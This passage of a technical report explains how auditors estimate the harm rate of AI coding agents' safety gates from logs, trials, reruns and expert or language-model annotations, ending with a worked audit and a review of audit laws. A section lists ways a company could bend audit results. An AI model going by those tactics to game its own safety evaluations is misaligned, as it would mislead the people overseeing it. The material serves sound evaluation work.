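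Hussain and colleagues tested their method on the Women's Health Initiative, which ran a trial of hormone therapy alongside an observational study. They hid the trial's results for some groups of women and added versions of the observational data that they had deliberately biased. In 1,184 such tests, the method kept the unbiased data 99% of the time. Its 95% intervals contained the hidden trial result 45% of the time, compared with 3% for a standard meta-analysis that combined all the datasets. Intervals from the unbiased data alone contained it only 44% of the time, possibly because trial results for small groups are noisy.

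### When a test finds nothing

If the trial of the gate had been a quarter of its size, its standard error would have been 2 points instead of 1. Estimate B would then have been 1.7 standard errors from the trial's result, and the auditor would have kept it. The range for production systems would have run from a fall of 7.1 points to a rise of 2.1. Hussain and colleagues' method reflects a test's weakness in its answer, which becomes less precise when the test fails to reject an estimate. A weak test is more dangerous when an auditor applies it to a single estimate and reports that the estimate passed.

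Suppose the company checks the 5% estimate for database changes by letting the agent apply 50 changes chosen at random. The true rate is 10.4%, but a test at the 5% significance level would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. With 400 changes, it would detect it nearly nine times in ten. Readers can't tell how sensitive the test was if the result is reported only as "consistent with a randomized trial". Before running the test, the auditor should calculate the smallest error it would probably detect, and then include that figure in the report.

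Williams and colleagues searched for new kinds of misbehavior in about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4 and found none. If one had occurred in 0.003% of replies, it would have appeared about 20 times, and almost certainly at least 10 times. They assumed that their audit never misses anything that appears 10 times. The evidence for this assumption is thin, since it comes from one fairly common misbehavior that the audit would have found in earlier data. Even if the assumption is right, the search can't rule out a disaster that happens once in ten million conversations.

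### Why none of these checks reaches the noise model

These checks all compare rates or distributions, but rival noise models can agree on all of those. In the four-outcome example, two noise models gave opposite answers for every episode with outcome 2 but the same average harm rate. Both models therefore fit the same log, predict the same rate for a later release and agree equally well with a randomized trial of any size. A simulator built on either model could be correct as Cornish and colleagues define it, because their definition covers distributions and not particular episodes. They think this is the strongest guarantee available for a process that involves chance.

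Data can sometimes refute an assumption about noise. If a policy raises the harm rate in even one recorded group, as in the gate example, it can't satisfy monotonicity. But once a noise model gives the right probabilities in every recorded group, more data of these kinds won't count against it.

An auditor can go further only by running something again with the same random numbers, which is possible for an agent's sampler. Suppose the four outcomes are tokens, and the two sets of probabilities come from two versions of a prompt. The auditor runs the first version, saves the random numbers and reuses them with the second. If the sampler uses Gumbel-max noise and the first run produces token 2, the second run will produce token 2 in 77% of cases and token 4 in the rest. It will never produce token 3, so a single change from token 2 to token 3 would refute the Gumbel-max model for that sampler.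 A sampler that divides the interval from 0 to 1 in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 would make that change every time.

This test requires the company to save its random numbers. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* recommends logging a random seed with every action so that engineers can verify the logged probabilities, and the same seed would work for this test. An auditor can also test sandboxed tools this way if their randomness comes from a seed. Users and outside services can't be replayed, so for them the auditor still has to report the range of answers that the possible noise models allow.

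## Collecting missing evidence and making the decision

A range that reflects all of the auditor's uncertainty is often too wide to act on. In the coding case, based on the log alone, harm under the strict gate could be anywhere from 10.0% to 45.1%, which includes values on both sides of the 25% ceiling. What to collect next depends on why the range is wide. If it is wide mainly because of chance, more episodes of the same kind will narrow it. If users chose actions for reasons that the log omits, the auditor needs a record of those reasons or data in which actions were assigned at random. If the log rarely includes the actions the target policy would take, the auditor needs new trials or informed predictions. More data on averages won't settle which noise model is right, though details of the incident may help.

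Before paying to collect any of this evidence, the auditor should work out the best result it could give. If even that result would lie inside the range, the money is better spent on something else.

### Aiming new trials at the gaps

Suppose an agent changed a database through the company's migration tool in 950 of 1,000 logged episodes and wrote to it directly in the other 50. A new agent would do each half the time. Li and colleagues propose a method called CAD for choosing trials to add to such a log. It scores a dataset by

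$$\Psi=\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_T(s,a)^2}{q(s,a)},$$

where $d_T(s,a)$ is how often the target policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, as a share of all its steps, and $q(s,a)$ is the same share in the data. The lowest possible score is 1, when the two match. The log scores $0.5^2/0.95+0.5^2/0.05=5.3$, nearly all of it from direct writes.

If the auditor adds 111 trials of direct writes, the new trials make up 10% of the data. The shares become 85.5% and 14.5%, and the score falls to 2.0. Using the same 111 trials to run the new agent would lower the score only to 2.9, because half of them would repeat what the log already shows. In this one-decision example, the effective sample size is the number of episodes divided by the score. It rises from 190 to about 550 with the targeted trials, and to about 380 with runs of the new agent.

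In longer episodes, an auditor can't start a trial at the point they want to study unless they have a saved state. For example, to see what happens after a half-finished migration, they first need the agent to start one. CAD therefore considers only patterns of state visits that some policy could produce. It uses the log to estimate how the environment responds and which states the target policy would visit, then runs the trials in three equal batches, updating its estimates after each. The final estimate applies marginal importance sampling to the log and trials together.

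Li and colleagues tested CAD on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft, and on human driving from Waymo's public dataset. In LunarLander, the target policy sometimes fired a side engine near the ground, which the logged policy rarely did. The target policy's true average score was about 14. In the driving test, the target was a learned policy, and the score penalized leaving the road or hitting something. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) of each estimate.

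| Test | Logged episodes | Trials | Log only | Trials with random actions | Trials of the target policy | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 1,000 | 50 | 11.0 | 12.7 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| LunarLander | 2,000 | 200 | 11.1 | 11.3 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 50 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 200 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Driving | 500 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.017 |

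A larger log did not help with the lander. With 5,000 logged landings and no trials, the typical error was 12.5. In the driving test, CAD's advantage was large with 50 trials but disappeared with 200, so an auditor who can run many trials may as well run the target policy.

The driving trials took place in a simulator, so they do not show that CAD is safe to use on a live system. A log may contain few direct writes because engineers know they are dangerous, and CAD would select more of them for trials. Its score does not account for the harm a trial might do or how much the outcomes vary. Li and colleagues also leave the design of trials for rare, very bad outcomes to future work.

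### Asking experts or language models

If a trial is too dangerous, the auditor can ask someone who knows the system what would have happened. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) calls such an answer a counterfactual annotation and shows that adding it to the log as another episode gives the wrong result even when the answer is correct.

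In a version of their example, the log has two episodes. One took place on a production system and ended in harm, and the other took place on a test system and ended well. The choice of command did not affect either outcome, so every policy has a harm rate of 50%. An expert reviews the production episode and correctly says the other command would have caused harm too. If the auditor adds this as a third episode, production systems look twice as common as test systems, and the estimated harm rate for a new policy rises to 67%.

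Tang and Wiens instead split each episode's weight between what happened and what the expert predicts, so that the episode still counts once. For a single decision with an annotation for every unused action, each episode contributes

$$\pi_T(a)\,Y+\sum_{a'\neq a}\pi_T(a')\,g_{a'},$$

where $Y$ is the logged outcome and $g_{a'}$ is the expert's predicted chance of harm after action $a'$. In the earlier backup example, the target policy makes a backup 90% of the time. Take an episode that had no backup and ended in harm. If the expert thinks a backup would have cut the chance of harm to 2%, the episode contributes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118.

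Errors in the experts' predictions carry over into the estimate. If the experts put the risk after a backup at 1% when it is really 2%, the estimated harm rate falls from the correct 3.8% to 3.35%. Asking the same experts about more episodes won't correct the error.

The expert's task is harder in longer episodes, because they have to predict whether harm would occur by the end if the *target* policy took over after the changed action. People are more likely to imagine the agent they know instead. Tang and Wiens measured the effect of this mistake in the sepsis simulator, using logs of 1,000 patients and scores between −1 and 1.

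| Annotations | Typical error | Worse policies judged at least as good as the old one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 34% |
| Perfect, added as extra episodes | 0.128 | 12% |
| Perfect, with split weights | 0.013 | 4.5% |
| Describing the old policy, with split weights | 0.070 | 22% |
| The same, after a correction fitted to the log | 0.028 | 4% |

The 12% for extra episodes looks good only because that method rejected nearly every policy, including 78% of those that were at least as good as the old one. The researchers computed all the annotations from the simulator, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate doctors or engineers would be. Because experts' time is expensive, Tang and Wiens advise asking for annotations only after a policy has passed every check on existing data.

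Language models are a cheaper source of annotations. In *APRIL*, Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) had five models predict a hospital patient's potassium or sodium level after a different dose from the one on record. They converted the predictions into scores and fitted a regression to the scores and the real records. When the log came from patients on low doses and the target policy from patients on high ones, the best annotations cut the error by 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. When the two policies were nearly the same, there was little error to remove. The gains leveled off after about 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium, and averaging two models' answers was no better than using the best one alone.

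These were single decisions about one blood value with a fairly predictable response. A coding agent's behavior after a refusal is much harder to predict, and a model from the same family might miss the same dangers as the agent. Mandyam and colleagues first had the models predict the results of doses patients had actually received. An auditor can run the same check by hiding the outcomes of some logged commands and having the model predict them, though good predictions for familiar commands don't guarantee good ones for commands the agent never tried.

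### Randomizing live decisions

A company can also fill gaps by randomizing some of its agent's live decisions and logging the probabilities. Suppose it refuses each risky command with probability one in twenty. In an episode with three risky commands, the chance of refusing all three is one in 8,000, so almost none of these episodes will show what a gate that always refuses would do. It is better to draw once, at the first risky command, and keep the gate on or off for the rest of the episode. A gated episode then has a weight of 20 however many refusals follow. And because the draw does not depend on the job, no hidden cause can have influenced it.

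The company should randomize only between options it could defend using for that user anyway. An occasional extra refusal mostly just delays the user. Randomly allowing commands the present rules block would expose people to a risk the company has already judged too high, and the people whose data are at stake may never have agreed to it. In medicine, randomized trials usually require equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. Agent trials that don't meet this condition should be run in a sandbox. If no sandbox is realistic enough, the auditor has to accept the wide range of estimates.

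In a *staged release*, the company gives the new policy to a small share of users and raises the share only if harm stays within limits it set beforehand. It should pick the early users at random, because volunteers and employees may do different work from other users. It should also wait long enough between stages for slow harms to appear.

Early stages are better at catching a bad policy than at approving a good one. Suppose the ceiling on the harm rate is 3% and the first stage has 500 episodes. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below the ceiling requires eight or fewer harms in that stage. A policy with a true rate of 2% would meet that limit only about a third of the time. Early stages can also miss rare disasters. If a disaster happens once in 10,000 episodes, the first 500 have a 95% chance of containing none.

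### The decision rule

Before anyone sees results, the company and the auditor write down how they will measure harm, the highest acceptable rate, and the tests that the estimate must pass. The auditor then calculates a range that allows for chance, gaps in coverage and, where people influenced the actions, hidden causes up to a stated strength. If the question concerns single episodes, the range must also cover the possible noise models. With $L$ and $U$ for the ends of the range and $c$ for the ceiling, the rule is:

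- Approve the policy if $U<c$.
- Refuse it if $L>c$.
- Otherwise, collect more evidence.

An estimate that fails one of the agreed falsification tests can't support approval, however low it is.

The plan also needs a deadline and a default decision. If the ceiling still lies inside the range when the money runs out, the auditor should refuse the new policy. Otherwise the company would gain by keeping poor records. But refusing a safety measure leaves the old policy running, which may be worse. Suppose the present harm rate is 34.5%, the ceiling is 25%, and a new gate would reduce harm to 30%. The auditor would refuse the gate, and the harm rate would stay at 34.5%. The plan should therefore include a fallback for when the old policy is itself above the ceiling, such as requiring a person to approve every risky command until a new policy passes the audit.

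### A worked audit

A company has a log of 10,000 episodes from a coding agent whose commands always ran. The company proposes a gate that refuses risky commands and lets the agent try again. Its plan defines harm as permanent loss or exposure of a user's data that is discovered within 30 days, and sets a ceiling of 3%. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Finding | Harm rate with the gate |
|---|---|---|
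| Count the logged harms | 400 in 10,000 episodes | (4% without the gate) |
| Replay the gate | No refusal in 9,000 episodes, 120 of them harmful. A refusal in 1,000, of which 20 already contained harm | 1.4% to 11.2% |
| Test the saved states, which exist for 600 of the 1,000 | Reruns without a refusal: 27% harmful. Log: 28%. The plan allowed a gap of 6 points | Test passed |
| Rerun the 600 with the refusal | 60 harmful | 1.9% to 5.8% |
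| Randomize the gate in new episodes like the other 400 | 30 of 300 gated episodes harmful | 2.2% |
| Allow for chance | Standard error of 0.15 points | 1.90% to 2.50% |
| Allow for reruns that understate harm | Up to 6 points in 6% of episodes | 1.90% to 2.86% |
| Search by hand for harms that the labels missed | None in 1,000 episodes | 1.90% to 3.22% |
| Extend the search | None in 4,000 episodes | 1.90% to 2.95% |
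| Decide | The whole range is below 3% | Approve |

Replay puts the number of harmful episodes between 140 (120 + 20) and 1,120 (120 + 1,000). The reruns fill in the unknown outcomes of 600 episodes, 60 of them harmful. The other 400 could not be rerun because they used outside services that no saved state could restore. Ten of those already contained harm at the refusal, so the total lies between 190 and 580. In the live trial, a random draw at the first risky command decided whether to apply the gate, and a tenth of the gated episodes ended in harm. Applying that rate to the 400 episodes adds 40 harms, for a total of 220.

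The 6-point allowance comes from experiments by Zhao and colleagues. With their lenient gate, live harm was about 0.8 points higher than the reruns had predicted. Since the gate affected only 14% of episodes, the reruns were off by about 6 points on those episodes. The search for missed harms covered the agreeing episodes, the reruns and the trial in proportion. If it finds none in $n$ episodes, the rate of missed harm is below about $3.7/n$ with 97.5% confidence. The audit needs no allowance for hidden causes, because the gate reads only logged input and the trial assigned it at random. The audit assumes that users will bring the same kind of work as before.

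The allowances take up nearly all of the margin between the central estimate of 2.2% and the ceiling. An auditor who had compared only those two numbers would have made the same decision without knowing how close it was.

The same figures also bound how many episodes the gate would harm or spare. It changes nothing in the 9,000 episodes without a refusal, so it can cause new harm in at most 80 of the 10,000 (0.8%). The harm rates alone would give an upper bound of 2.2%. Of the 1,000 episodes with a refusal, 280 ended in harm in the log, and about 100 would with the gate. The gate would therefore have prevented harm in 180 to 260 of the 280. Ignoring sampling error, the probability of necessity for an incident chosen at random from the 280 is between 64% and 93%, whatever the noise model. For a particular incident, the probability could still be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

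### How an interested party could bend the result

A company that wants approval can lower its harm estimate through many choices that can each look reasonable on their own. If a quarter of the harms come to light after the first week, counting only those found within seven days lowers the estimate from 2.2% to 1.65% without preventing any harm. A severity score can also lower the estimate by giving low weight to whichever harm the new policy causes, much as the choice of score reversed the ranking in the health-coach study.

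Subgroups give a company more ways to get the result it wants. If a change has no effect and the company tests it in 20 separate subgroups at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference. A company can also hide a real harm by merging the group that suffers it into a larger one. In a dispute about a single incident, each side can choose the noise model that favors it. In the four-outcome example, three noise models put the chance of harm for the same episode at 0%, 23% and 100%.

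Stopping a search when the results look good is harder to spot. The worked audit extended its search after the upper end came out at 3.22%. This was harmless because even a perfect result in the first 1,000 episodes could not have led to approval. If the first search could have led to approval, the plan should have divided the permitted 5% risk of error between the two searches.

To make such choices visible, the audit report should include:

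- The dated plan, and every change to it with the reason.
- Every harm measure, subgroup and noise model that anyone tried, with its result.
- For single episodes, the range without a noise assumption, before any figure that depends on one.
- The number of trials, reruns and annotations, including those the auditor discarded.
- Who chose the harm measure and the ceiling, and who paid the auditor.

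An outside party with access to the log should also be able to repeat the calculation. The company could still write a lenient plan, so someone else, such as a customer or a regulator, should help define harm and set the ceiling.

### What audit laws require

An Illinois law, SB 315, covers part of this. The governor signed it in July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer of the largest models must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must describe the audit's methods and the information it reviewed, and the developer must publish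 the report with any permitted redactions. The comparable laws in California and New York don't require such an audit, according to Morrison Foerster.

Under the audit clause, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements, which include following the developer's own published safety framework. The clause does not mention estimates from logs or require the auditor to assess how much harm a different policy would have done. The framework concerns catastrophes, which the law defines as single incidents that contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, so a deleted customer database would not normally count.

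The European Union's AI Act comes closer to the decision rule. Article 9, which Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces, requires companies to test high-risk systems before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A harm measure and a ceiling fixed in advance would fit that wording, but it is unclear from the clause whether an estimate from logs counts as a test. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules on high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III now start on December 2, 2027. These rules may not cover an ordinary coding agent.
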